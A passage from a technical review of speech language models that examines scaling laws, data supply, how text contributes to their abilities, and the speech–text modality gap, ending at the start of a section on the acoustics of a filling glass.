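The 10²⁸ figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast, because it extends a trend more than seven orders of magnitude beyond training runs that span about five. The trend's exponent is also so small that rounding it to three decimal places makes the figure uncertain by a factor of nearly three.

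Cuervo and Marxer warn that their projections are probably optimistic. Scores grow more slowly as they approach their ceiling, and the ceiling may be lower for speech because less language fits into the model's context window. The Pythia models were also trained on more text than was efficient for their size, so a more efficiently trained text model would have been harder for speech models to match.

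Another weakness makes the projections of required computing power look too high. Ramapuram and colleagues point out that Cuervo and Marxer used the same training settings at every computing budget, which is known to work poorly as models grow. Better settings might have given the larger models higher scores and a steeper curve.

Using raw accuracy may distort the result even more. A model that guesses scores 50%, which the power law counts as half of full ability. Below about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the power law predicts that a model will do worse than guessing on Story Cloze. After correcting for guessing, the best speech model scores 13% and would have to reach Pythia's 52%. If the corrected score followed a power law with the same slope at the best model, the projected total for Story Cloze would drop from 10²⁸ to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and the total for grammar from 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10²⁴.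 The Story Cloze data can hardly settle which curve is right, because even the best speech model scores less than seven points above guessing.

The law is also limited to speech models trained without text and on HuBERT units. Adding text would speed up learning, and HuBERT units discard the acoustic detail that a general audio model needs, as *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) notes. With GSLM2, which uses a different design, Higuchi and colleagues narrowed the gap with text models by two orders of magnitude. If that gain is counted in computing power, the grammar projection falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴. They did not test Story Cloze, where the projection is worst.

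The 2024 law shows that the methods of that year used computing power inefficiently. In the long run, it matters more whether better methods make speech models improve faster as computing power grows or only give them a head start, because a head start counts for less and less if the rate of improvement stays low.

### Stories that fit in the window

One easy improvement is to change what the recordings are about. Cuervo and Marxer's models got better at picking story endings after training on computer-read stories from a synthetic collection called Tiny Stories. Cuervo and Marxer chose it because each whole story fits in a small model's context window.

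Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization*, measured the effect of adding such stories to a large collection of audiobooks. They used HuBERT units and a model that started from the weights of a small text model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The stories gave the model about 60% more units to train on. Its Story Cloze score rose from 53.4% to 57.3% and its Topic Cloze score from 71.0% to 79.6%, while its grammar score barely changed. By Cuervo and Marxer's exponents, gains of that size would normally take 60 to 100 times as much computing power.

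Maimon and colleagues tested the scaling law more directly by training the best speech model they could in 24 hours on one modest graphics card. Their model, Slam, also started from Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table compares its performance with the law's prediction for the same amount of computing power.

| | Grammar | Story Cloze | Topic Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the scaling law | 56.9% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
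| Slam without synthetic stories | 56.6% | 53.5% | 71.1% |
| Slam with synthetic stories | 56.5% | 55.6% | 78.0% |
| The same, after preference training | 58.9% | 58.0% | 82.0% |

Without the stories, Slam did about as well as the law predicts, even though it started from a text model and had a good deal of tuning. Nearly all of its advantage before preference training came from the stories. The comparison is imperfect because Cuervo and Marxer's training mix also contained synthetic stories.

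The last row involves a different kind of training, in which Slam spent half an hour learning to prefer the right continuation of a sentence to a wrong one. The 47,000 training examples, read aloud by a computer, closely resemble the items in the story tests, so some of the improvement may come from practising the format.

Maimon and colleagues then repeated the training with about ten times as much computing power. Before preference training, the Story Cloze score rose from 55.6% to 58.2%, a factor of 1.05, compared with the 1.04 expected from a tenfold increase and an exponent of 0.017. Grammar and Topic Cloze scores improved somewhat less than expected from their exponents. This is only one pair of training runs, but it suggests that the recipe raised scores without making them grow faster with computing power. Poli and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced HuBERT units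 with SpidR units.

The benefit of the stories is also narrow. Tiny Stories and Story Cloze both consist of short tales about everyday life, so training on one prepares a model well for the other. Nobody has shown that the model also learns more about ferries, chemistry or elections. The experiments do show that how much an hour of speech helps depends on the recordings. When Maimon and colleagues added talks, parliamentary debates and other varied recordings to the audiobooks and stories, most scores fell slightly, which they attribute to a small model struggling with more complex sound.

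### Longer units

Another way to save computing power is to make each unit cover more speech. Cuervo and Marxer did this by merging common runs of HuBERT units, a method called unigram tokenisation. The loss kept falling with computing power about as well as before, but the test scores improved more slowly, and Story Cloze scores didn't seem to improve at all. This weakens the case that better prediction must eventually bring knowledge, because over the range they tested, a model could get better at predicting speech without getting better at choosing sensible story endings.

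Syllables have worked better. In *SyllableLM*, Baade, Peng and Harwath (2024) locate them without transcripts by using HuBERT's prediction errors. They hide one second of a recording, slide the gap along, and record how well HuBERT predicts each hidden moment. HuBERT predicts a syllable poorly when all of it is hidden but much better once its beginning or end is audible, so these jumps in accuracy mark approximate boundaries. They then train an encoder to produce similar vectors throughout each stretch between boundaries, use its output to improve the boundaries, and cluster the stretches' average vectors into units.

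For a fair comparison, the same 90-million-parameter network was trained from random weights on the same 55,000 hours of audiobooks for each type of unit. The last two rows show its results with phones and syllables taken from transcripts.

| Units | Per second | Words | Grammar | Topic Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT units | 19.5 | 69.7% | 55.5% | 69.0% |
| HuBERT units, common runs merged | 9.8 | 61.8% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
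| Syllable-like units | 6.25 | 72.1% | 62.9% | 70.2% |
| Syllable-like units | 5.0 | 67.6% | 63.2% | 69.0% |
| Phones from transcripts | 12.5 | 81.4% | 68.8% | 80.6% |
| Syllables from transcripts | 5.0 | 79.5% | 69.3% | 76.6% |

Switching from HuBERT units to syllable-like ones raised the grammar score by more than seven points and the Topic Cloze score by about one. Based on Cuervo and Marxer's scaling exponent, the same grammar gain without the switch would take nearly 400 times as much computing power.

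Shorter sequences can't be the main reason for the gain, because merging common runs also halved the length and made every score worse. The results with transcripts also suggest this, since phones did better than the much longer syllables on words and Topic Cloze. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, gives a theoretical reason to expect only a modest effect. A perfect predictor would need the same number of bits to encode a sentence whatever units it used, because the units only divide up the same sounds differently. If "York" always follows "New", a perfect predictor gives "York" a probability of 1 and needs no extra bits to encode it. The choice of units matters only because real models have limited capacity. Kamper trained small transformers on phonetic transcripts of audiobooks and found that words needed 28.1 bits per second of speech and phones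 29.6, only 5% more. So the syllable-like units probably help mainly because they are more consistent from one speaker to the next.

Syllable-like units may also make the curve steeper, which neither SpidR nor the synthetic stories appear to do. *ZeroSyl* compares its syllable-like units with SpidR's on 600, 6,000 and 60,000 hours of audiobooks. The grammar score levelled off with SpidR's units but kept rising steeply with ZeroSyl's, which were ahead from 6,000 hours on. On Topic Cloze, ZeroSyl's units started behind and had caught up by 60,000 hours, though they remained worse for recognising words. The evidence about the slope is weak because the comparison covers only three amounts of data and one network size, and ZeroSyl's units came from a larger encoder than SpidR's.

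Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Sylber, another syllable-like tokeniser, in models that started from text weights. After 960 hours of audiobooks, the Sylber models did little better than guessing on Topic Cloze, while the HuBERT model scored 65%. With all the audiobooks and synthetic stories, the best Sylber version scored 80.2% and the HuBERT model 79.6%, and Sylber was also about four points ahead on grammar. It used a fifth as many units and took about a third of the training time. However, the speech it generated made less sense, with a transcript perplexity of 183, compared with 86 for the HuBERT model. The comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues had to set different length limits for the two kinds of unit, but a difference this large suggests that units should not be judged by multiple-choice tests alone.

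### Apple's diffusion models

In an April 2026 study at Apple, Ramapuram and colleagues asked whether abandoning units would help, using diffusion models that predict spectral frames. They trained models of several sizes at each of ten computing budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOPs. Across all the budgets, the models ranged from about 600,000 to 11.5 billion parameters. They trained on 7 million hours of conversations, filtered from a larger collection to keep only recordings that were longer than five minutes and at least 99% English. Unlike Cuervo and Marxer, they adjusted the training settings to the size of each model.

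Researchers can't easily read the probability of a recording from a diffusion model, which rules out tests like Story Cloze. Ramapuram and colleagues instead compared the phonemes in generated and real speech. They ran a phoneme recogniser over both and counted how often each sequence of one to five phonemes occurred. If p and q are the two sets of frequencies and m is their average, the measure is

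pJSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero if generated and real speech use every sequence equally often. It improved predictably with computing power, and for sequences of five phonemes the fitted law predicted new results to within about 1%.

That is good evidence that the models kept learning which sounds go together in English. We can infer little from it about whether they learned what words mean, because five phonemes make up a word or two at most. A model that produced common words in random order could still do fairly well.

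The loss followed a law much like Cuervo and Marxer's, with one extra exponent. The estimated floor, E, was 0.0055, and the best model in the scaling study reached 0.0061. According to the fit, only a tenth of that loss could be removed, yet the models were far from producing coherent speech. Either the estimated floor was wrong, or the difference between fluent nonsense and meaningful speech has very little effect on the loss when a model predicts frames.

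The 16-billion-parameter model that the team trained next had a loss of 0.0047, below the estimated floor, so the floor is not a general limit. Ramapuram and colleagues conclude that it depends on the representation and the model, not on speech itself. But they changed several things at once. The larger model received five minutes of context instead of ten seconds, which by itself should make the continuation easier to predict. It also had indirect help from text through Whisper's frozen encoder. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust estimated floors, including the 1.73 for HuBERT units, but it doesn't show that a model with no help from text could get below this one.

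Lowering the loss improved the phoneme measure from 0.23 to 0.18, but the model still didn't produce the long, coherent expressive speech the team wanted. Given the model's size, this is the most discouraging result for the view that scale is enough, though it applies mainly to spectral frames.

Ramapuram and colleagues also argue that their approach uses computing power more efficiently than text models do. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the best balance was 245 frames per parameter, equivalent to about 12 text tokens, compared with the usual 20 for text models. But this ratio only describes how to divide computing power between model size and data, not how much ability results.

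### How much speech there is

Computing power is only useful if there is enough speech to train on. At the usual estimate of four text tokens a second, an hour of continuous speech contains 3,600 × 4 = 14,400 text tokens. Real recordings give a similar figure. Kamper found 9.4 million words in 960 hours of audiobooks, or about 13,000 tokens an hour. The table uses 14,400.

| Collection | Hours of speech | Equivalent in text tokens |
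|---|---|---|
| Cuervo and Marxer | 160,000 | 2.3 billion |
| GSLM2 | 6 million | 86 billion |
| Apple, filtered | 7 million | 100 billion |
| A hypothetical larger collection | 100 million | 1.4 trillion |
| Text used for Qwen2.5 | 1.25 billion | 18 trillion |

A developer would need well over a billion hours of speech to match the number of words used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 text models, released in 2024. Even 100 million hours, 14 times Apple's filtered collection, would provide only 8% as many words. Pythia, a modest text model, was trained on the equivalent of about 21 million hours.

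If everyone on Earth spoke for one minute, they would produce more than 130 million hours of speech. But people rarely record ordinary conversation, and developers can't freely use many of the recordings that exist. Preparing recordings for training also removes some of their value. Higuchi and colleagues cut out the gaps without speech and split the rest into pieces of at most 90 seconds, so no piece in their six million hours contains a long explanation from start to finish.

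Training on the same recordings several times makes them go further. Cuervo and Marxer fitted a formula for how much repetition is worth:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different units, R is the number of extra passes through them, and D′ is the amount of fresh speech that would have been equally useful. The constant R* was estimated at 25 for speech, compared with about 15 for text, so repeated speech loses value more slowly than repeated text. Ten passes are worth about 8.6 times the original data. By this estimate, 100 million hours could be worth 860 million, which is enough for the grammar projection but far short of the 7 billion projected for Story Cloze. The formula comes from small models and at most about ten passes. Repetition also can't teach a model anything the speakers never mentioned, which matters more for knowledge of the world than for grammar.

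A larger model can also make up for some missing data. Ramapuram and colleagues found that the exact balance between model size and data mattered less as computing budgets grew. At their highest budgets, a developer could use a much larger model and much less speech than the optimum and still get almost the same loss.

The strongest reason to think that the shortage can be overcome is that children learn from far less speech. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates that a child hears at most 30 to 40 million words by the age of three. GSLM2's recordings contain about 1,600 times as many. The study found that children gain more vocabulary from each new stretch of language as they learn, whereas language models, including some trained on speech addressed to children, gain at a constant proportional rate. It suggests that this acceleration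 may explain why children need so much less data. If so, the number of hours that a speech model needs depends heavily on how it learns, and the projections above hold only for methods that don't speed up in this way.

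## How much of the ability of speech models comes from text

Speech-only models improve so slowly with computing power that most developers now use text somewhere in training. Judging what such a model learned from sound requires knowing where text was used and what it contributed. Several recent experiments vary the text used in training while keeping most other things fixed.

### Where the text comes in

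TWIST uses the simplest method, in which text contributes only through the starting weights, taken from a model trained on text. The later training on speech doesn't connect the speech units for "ferry" with the written word. The starting weights could still help because the text model may have learned skills that apply to any form of language, such as keeping track of a sentence's subject.

Interleaving connects speech and text by mixing them in the same training sequence. In *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025) first used a speech recogniser to mark where each word in a recording begins and ends. They then picked stretches averaging ten words until these covered 30% of the recording, turned them into speech units, and left the rest as text. In a shortened example, a model might receive "the ferry from" as text, "Dover is about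 to" as units and "dock in Calais" as text again. To predict the units well, the model has to use the text before them. Maimon and colleagues trained their SIMS family of models this way, and Meta used the same approach for SpiritLM.

A model can also generate text before the speech, as Moshi does, so that the speech follows a written plan. Finally, developers can use distillation, which trains the speech model to match a frozen text model's probabilities for the next word.

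The table uses figures that Maimon and colleagues collected. Every model except the first started from a text model's weights.

| Model | Other use of text | Training tokens | Grammar | Story Cloze | Topic Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 823M speech-only model | none | 82 billion | 61.3% | 56.7% | 78.0% |
| TWIST-7B | none | 36 billion | 59.0% | 55.3% | 74.1% |
| SpiritLM 7B | interleaving | 100 billion | 58.3% | 61.0% | 82.9% |
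| Moshi 7B | text before speech | 720 billion | 58.8% | 60.8% | 83.0% |
| SIMS 7B | interleaving | 15 billion | 59.8% | 66.7% | 88.3% |

Starting from a text model's weights seems to do little on its own. TWIST-7B scored below a speech-only model an eighth of its size, although the smaller model had more training data, including some short stories. Models that also used text during speech training did better on both story tests, but none beat the speech-only model on grammar. This fits the results of GSLM2, which learned words and grammar very well without text.

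SIMS leads SpiritLM partly because the usual story tests are recorded in the same computer voice as the synthetic stories in SIMS's training data. When Maimon and colleagues had four other voices read the test, SIMS's Story Cloze score fell from 66.7% to 60.3%, below SpiritLM's 62.8%. The problem is clearer in a smaller experiment, where a model trained only on synthetic stories scored 61.3% with the familiar voice and 54.8% with the others. Some of the gains from synthetic stories in earlier studies may therefore come from a familiar voice rather than better common sense.

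### What interleaving does to the scaling curve

Maimon and colleagues trained several dozen interleaved models, most of them based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They compared models of different sizes at fixed compute budgets between 2 × 10¹⁸ and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The models scored higher than Cuervo and Marxer's law predicts for speech-only models trained with the same compute, and their scores rose faster as compute increased. SIMS is thus one of the few cases in which a change of method seems to have made the scaling curve steeper. The slope is uncertain because Qwen2.5 comes in only a few sizes.

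The best balance between model size and training data for a given compute budget also changed. At 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, Cuervo and Marxer's scaling law gives an optimum of 463 million parameters and 72 billion tokens of speech. Maimon and colleagues got their best result with 7 billion parameters and only 4.2 billion tokens, 40% to 50% of which were text.

The most likely reason is that a larger text model contains more knowledge. The choice of starting text model mattered a great deal, sometimes more than size. Starting from Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters gave better results than starting from three other text models with 1.3 to 1.7 billion.

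The FLOP counts leave out the training of the text model. Maimon and colleagues justify this by saying that anyone can download one, which is reasonable for a developer on a budget. But the omission makes the comparison with speech-only models a misleading measure of what learning from speech requires. If the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was trained on all 18 trillion tokens of Alibaba's collection, its training took about 8 × 10²³ FLOPs, 1,200 times as many as it then took to turn it into the largest SIMS model.

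To separate the effects of interleaving and starting weights, Maimon and colleagues trained three versions of a small model. One started from text weights and trained on interleaved data, one started from text weights but trained only on speech, and one started from random weights and trained on interleaved data. Interleaving improved the story scores after as few as 5,000 training steps, and its advantage grew with further training. The advantage of text weights was less stable. The model with random weights gradually caught up on loss, as one would expect if text only speeds up learning, but not clearly on story scores. They did not train a version with random weights and no text, which would have been the most informative about whether world models can emerge from speech alone.

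### Training from scratch on speech and transcripts

*Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (February 2026) describes SODA, a family of models that start from random weights but still train on a lot of text. Their training mix is 5% ordinary web text and 95% transcribed speech, taken from about 300,000 hours of English recordings. Each utterance appears next to its transcript, with either the audio or the text first. The Mimi codec represents each moment of audio with eight codes, or 100 tokens a second. The researchers chose 5% web text after trying shares up to 50%. Even 2.5% made the models much better at predicting text, but anything above 5% made them worse at predicting audio.

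They then trained 64 models at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and found the best model size N and number of tokens D at each budget C:

N ∝ C^0.367 and D ∝ C^0.579

Since compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens (C ≈ 6ND), the exponents for the optimal N and D should add up to 1. SODA's were fitted separately and add up to 0.95, which gives some idea of the error. By SODA's law, the optimal ratio rises from 13 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 58 at 10²³. The best SIMS model at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs had only 0.6 tokens per parameter. The two studies use different audio tokens, but the main difference is probably that SIMS inherited most of its language ability, while SODA had to learn it.

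The largest SODA model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. Training it took 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, slightly more than training the text model Pythia 6.9B. The table shows how the scores changed with size. HellaSwag is a written test where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene from four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Parameters | Spoken grammar | Spoken words | Acoustic changes (SALMon) | HellaSwag, in text | Transcription errors |
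|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 50.1% | 56.3% | 70.0% | 28.7% | 28.1% |
| 600 million | 51.2% | 58.9% | 70.1% | 35.8% | 10.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.4% | 60.6% | 70.6% | 44.5% | 7.0% |
| 4 billion | 52.4% | 61.8% | 70.4% | 52.6% | 5.0% |

The largest model transcribes speech well and has learned a fair amount about everyday scenes, but it can hardly tell a grammatical spoken sentence from an ungrammatical one. So learning language from text doesn't automatically make a model better at predicting speech, even when the same model can convert one into the other.

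Much of SODA's weakness comes from acoustic detail. With the same computing power, a version that received only Mimi's semantic code scored 58.6% on grammar. Adding the acoustic codes cut this to 50.9%, and adding transcripts as well left it at 50.4%. Unlike SIMS, SODA switches from speech to text only between utterances. Text may improve a model's speech only if the model switches mid-sentence, but no experiment has directly compared the two arrangements.

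The researchers also tested whether a text model's weights make a better starting point than random weights. They trained models with 600 million and 1.7 billion parameters from each, using Qwen3 as the text model. The models that started from Qwen3 were less stable, and the larger one had a transcription error rate of 17.3%, compared with 7.0% for the model of the same size that started from random weights. Both kinds of model scored similarly on tests of spoken words and acoustic changes, but the models that started from random weights never caught up on written tests. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model that started from random weights scored 44.5% on HellaSwag, compared with 47.1% for the one that started from Qwen3. The researchers recommend random weights for general audio work and text weights where knowledge or reasoning matters most.

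SODA was trained "from scratch" only in the sense that its weights started out random. Its knowledge of everyday scenes could still come from the transcripts or web pages in its training data, and the tests that show this knowledge are written. Starting from a text model's weights did not help, however, when the researchers trained 600-million-parameter models to translate speech into English while keeping the speaker's voice. A model that started from Qwen3 did no better than one that started from random weights. On Spanish, the two scored 3.0 and 3.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while a model that started from SODA scored 13.5.

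### A hundred million hours

*MiMo-Audio* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2025) makes the strongest claim of emergence. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on more than 100 million hours of audio and compared the result to GPT-3, the text model that popularized the finding that a large enough network can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

The researchers tracked the model's performance on four tasks during training. The first two used exam questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. The model read the questions in one task and heard them in the other, and it answered aloud in both. In the third, the prompt contained 16 pairs of recordings in which two people said the same sentence, and the model had to repeat a new sentence in the second person's voice. The fourth was translation between spoken English and Chinese. Scores on all four tasks stayed near zero until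 about 0.7 trillion tokens of training, then rose sharply and levelled off. The finished model answered 69.1% of the exam questions correctly when it heard them and spoke its answers, compared with 72.5% when it read them and wrote its answers.

Text entered this model at almost every stage:

- The weights came from Xiaomi's text model MiMo-7B.
- The codec learned to support text prediction as well as to rebuild sound, and the text objective had ten times the weight.
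- Automatic transcripts helped Xiaomi select recordings, partly for how much knowledge they contained.
- Training included 3.8 trillion text tokens, nearly three times as many as 100 million hours of speech would contain.
- When generating speech, the model alternated between five text tokens and five stretches of audio.

In the second stage of training, errors on text had a weight of 100, while errors on the eight audio codes had a combined weight of 36.

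The timing of the jump also suggests a less dramatic explanation. Xiaomi trained the model only to predict text during the first stage, which covered 2.6 trillion tokens. The part of the network that produces audio codes didn't begin training until the second stage, so the 0.7 trillion tokens presumably count from there. All four tasks require speech output, so the model would have failed them until that part worked, whatever else it had learned.

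Gradual progress in speaking could easily look like a sudden leap. The model produces audio in stretches of 0.16 seconds, so a 1.6-second answer takes ten of them. Suppose a listener can understand the answer only if all ten are correct. If the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 60% to 95%, the chance of an intelligible answer rises from 0.6% to 60%.

The jump on the exam questions probably shows when the model became able to say what it had already learned from text. Showing anything more would require a version trained from random weights without text. By contrast, the result for changing voices is good evidence that prediction at a very large scale can produce a general skill with sound, because text cannot teach a model how one person's voice differs from another's, and *MiMo-Audio* reports that the training data did not include this task. However, this skill concerns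 voices and not what people talk about. The SODA researchers, who used far less audio, report no strong emergent skills.

Training on more audio also didn't guarantee that a model used tone better. In the emotion test from *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, continuations from MiMo-Audio, which was trained on more audio, matched the speaker's emotion 48% of the time, compared with 60% for Llama-Mimi-8B.

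### Reading written words inside a listening model

If interleaved models draw on what they learned from text, there should be signs of it inside the network. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, looked for these signs in SIMS models and in variants they trained. The models receive and predict speech units, and they are not trained to transcribe.

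The researchers used three methods to decode the vectors in the middle of the network. The first, the logit lens, treats a middle layer as if it were the last. If h is the vector at some layer, the model's own output matrix W turns it into a probability for every item in the vocabulary, which includes both speech units and pieces of written words:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

The second method, the latent lens, takes the vectors the same model produces when it reads each word and finds the one nearest to h. The third trains a linear probe to identify the word.

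They wrote 282 short prompts, each with one obvious answer, such as "The color of grass is" or "The capital of France is", and converted them to synthetic speech. They counted a word as recovered if it was among the ten most likely candidates at any layer, for any of the speech units that make up the word.

The best model has 3 billion parameters and started from Llama 3.2. Under the logit lens, its first two or three layers favoured speech units. From there to about layer 25, nearly all the probability was on written words, and the last few layers returned to speech units. The logit lens recovered 62% of the spoken words, the latent lens 68% and the probe 88%. Sometimes the next word was readable too. For example, while the model processed "the capital of the United Kingdom is", the word "London" appeared in its middle layers although nobody had said it.

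The recovery criterion is generous. A typical word covers six units, so with 28 layers and ten candidates each time, it gets well over a thousand chances to appear. But the result holds up under stricter tests. Unrelated words that are equally common in text appeared much less often. The share was still 37% when only the most likely candidate counted, and 34% when only the last unit of each word counted. It was higher, at 72%, for 2,100 natural recordings from seven collections.

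Mistakes in the decoding suggest that the model works from sound. The logit lens showed "king" before "kingdom" and "pack" before "Pakistan", and it showed "line" for "lime".

Sternberg and colleagues then varied the starting weights and the training data. The table gives the share of items that the logit lens recovered.

| Starting weights | Training data | Spoken word | Next word | Answer to the prompt |
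|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model (published SIMS) | speech, text, one-third interleaved | 61.9% | 23.9% | 41.6% |
| Text model (retrained) | speech, text, one-third interleaved | 48.8% | 15.3% | 26.4% |
| Text model | speech, text, five-sixths interleaved | 2.7% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Text model | speech and text, kept separate | 3.8% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Text model | speech only | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
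| Random | speech and text, kept separate | 5.8% | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Random | speech, text, one-third interleaved | 2.2% | 5.8% | 7.2% |

Neither starting from a text model's weights nor interleaving speech with text was enough alone. The model trained only on speech started from Llama 3.2's text-trained weights, but the words in its speech data hardly ever appeared in written form. Llama-Mimi was trained in a similar way, which may explain why it could complete almost none of the facts in Known-1000, even if it had retained many of them. The failure of the model trained on five-sixths interleaved data is harder to explain. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that it was trained too little on pure speech and pure text.

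They also tested factual knowledge without using the written vocabulary. They played each model a true statement and a false one, such as "the color of a banana is yellow" and "the color of a banana is red", and checked whether it gave the true one a higher probability. Models with more readable words did better, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The correlation with next-word recovery was 0.65.

This is weak evidence that internal transcription produces the factual knowledge. The reported significance levels imply that the comparison covers only 14 models. Those that combine text weights with interleaving start with more facts and also learn to link speech to text, so both scores could rise together even if neither caused the other. Sternberg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested for cause. One could do so by erasing the written word from the middle layers and checking whether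 the model still scores the yellow banana higher.

For the question of emergence, the choice of decoder is a more serious limit. The logit lens can only translate a model's vectors into written words. A model trained from random weights on recordings alone would have nothing in its training to make it store information in that form. If it had learned where the Dover ferry goes, it might represent Calais as a pattern that no text model shares, and the lens would miss it. The latent lens has the same limit, because it needs vectors from text that the model has processed. A probe could find such a pattern, since it learns its own mapping from vectors to words. But the logit lens was the only decoder that Sternberg and colleagues used to compare all the variants. The 0.2% therefore shows that speech-only training failed to connect the model's representations with written words, but not what else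 the model represented.

### Writing each word before saying it

If the middle of the network already works in text, a developer could have the model write that text out. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* does this one word at a time, with a system called TGSLM. During training, a special symbol is placed at a random word boundary in each recording. The model only listens until it reaches the symbol, then alternates between writing a word and saying it. Placing the same symbol at the end of a spoken prompt makes the model start writing and speaking its response.

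The researchers compared versions with 0.8 billion parameters, all based on Qwen3 and trained on 21,300 hours of speech. The table gives the perplexity of the transcribed continuations.

| How the model continues a spoken prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Speech only | 151.7 |
| Speech only, after interleaved training | 164.1 |
| Each word as text, then as speech | 58.9 |
| The same, after also writing down the prompt | 62.2 |
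| Each word as text, then as speech, with distillation and extra text training | 51.0 |
| Text ahead of speech, with a correct transcript of the prompt | 40.7 |
| Real recordings | 43.8 |

Predicting the word first removed most of the perplexity gap between the speech-only model and real recordings. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of how much sense speech makes, because predictable text scores better, and one model scored better than real speakers. But repetition doesn't explain the improvement, because the text-first continuations were no more repetitive than the others.

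The gain came from having the model plan the next word in text. Asking it to write down the prompt as well gave no benefit, which would make sense if it already recognised the words internally, as the SIMS models do.

Interleaving made no difference in this experiment, although it had helped SIMS. The interleaved model received only about half as much speech per training step, which put it at a disadvantage. The tests also differed, because SIMS mostly had to choose between two endings, while these models had to produce their own. An interleaved model has learned from text but has no text to guide it when it generates speech.

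For the distilled version, the frozen teacher was the original Qwen3 model, which received the correct transcript while the speech model received the audio. The researchers thus deliberately copied the text model's predictions about the world into the speech model. The continuations matched the speaker's emotion almost as often without text first (56% of the time) as with it (58%).

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (Chou, Zhou and Livescu, 2026), examined which abilities text improves. They trained text-only, speech-only and speech-text models from the same small text model, using about 10,000 hours each of varied online recordings, audiobooks, and web sentences read by a computer. In the speech-text models, the text ran slightly ahead of the speech. Adding text made the content much more coherent but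 barely changed how well short sequences of speech sounds matched real speech. The continuations also sounded a little less like the original speaker. During training, the text predictions improved before the speech predictions.

That pattern supports the idea that models learn how speech sounds from audio and what people are likely to say from text. But all the models started from weights trained on text, so the experiment measures only the value of additional text, and the total contribution of text is probably larger.

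### Why a model does worse when it listens

Even with this help, speech models usually perform worse in speech than in text. The largest SIMS model picked the right story ending 72.5% of the time when the stories were in text and 60.3% when they were in speech. The text model it came from scored 75.1%. The drop from text to speech, called the modality gap, could mean that speech training destroyed knowledge or that the model can't use its knowledge when the input is speech.

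Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, found a way to measure the two separately. Let Q be the original text model and P the same model after speech training. For many passages, they compared the probabilities for the next word:

forgetting = KL(Q given text ‖ P given text)

misalignment = KL(P given text ‖ P given speech)

Suppose the original model completes "the ferry from Dover docks in" with "Calais". If the speech-trained model no longer does so, even when the passage is given as text, it has lost that fact. If it still predicts "Calais" from text but not from audio, speech and text are misaligned.

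The researchers trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in different ways and tested them on six sets of questions about science, common sense and everyday situations. The models answered in text, so the tests measure only the effect of spoken input. Misalignment between speech and text explained 75% of the differences in the models' performance on spoken questions. Forgetting what they had learned from text explained 46% on its own, but only about 5% more once misalignment was accounted for. At least in these models, most of the knowledge survived speech training, but the models had difficulty using it when the questions were spoken.

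Ordinary training on more speech made misalignment worse. Cuervo and colleagues attribute this partly to the recordings' topics. They sorted texts and transcripts into 64 subject areas and found that web text covered most of them, while two of the largest public speech collections were concentrated in a few. A model trained on such speech shifts towards the topics common in audiobooks and podcasts.

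Their remedy, SALAD, combines distillation with a small amount of synthetic speech. The model first learns to match the text model's predictions on 141,600 hours of natural recordings. The researchers then find the subjects on which the two models' predictions still differ most and add synthetic speech generated from texts on those subjects, which increases the amount of speech by only 1%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this second step raised the score on elementary science questions from 65.5% to 76.7%. Across all six tests, the finished model scored 4.6 points below the original text model. Transcribing the questions with Whisper and passing them to the text model lowered its score by 2.5 points.

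SALAD's success is evidence that speech is not too noisy to convey knowledge. A network can answer spoken science questions nearly as well as written ones, provided that a text model has already learned the science. This doesn't show that a network could learn the science from speech, and the narrow range of subjects in natural recordings is a reason to doubt that it could.

Some newer systems use no text while they run. *MOSS-Speech* (2025) describes a "true speech-to-speech" model that answers spoken questions in speech without generating text in between. But it is built on a trained text model, whose weights are frozen during part of the speech training to preserve what it learned from text. Its developers consider this an advantage because most of the knowledge stays in the text model, so they don't need to collect large amounts of fact-rich speech.

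## What sounds other than speech could teach

Speech models get much of their information about the world from text, but very little text describes how the sound of a glass changes in pitch as it fills. A network that learned such things from audio would have information about the physical world that transcripts lack.

### The filling glass

Water running into a glass makes the air above it resonate, as in an organ pipe closed at one end. As the water rises, the column of air gets shorter and the pitch climbs. Bagad, Tapaswi and colleagues (2024), in *The Sound of Water*, start from the standard formula for a cylinder:

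f = c / (4(l + 0.62R))

Here f is the pitch, c the speed of sound, l the length of the air column and R the radius of the glass. As a glass 12 centimetres deep with a radius of 3 centimetres fills, the pitch rises from about 620 hertz to about 1,090 when the glass is half full and about 4,600 at the brim.

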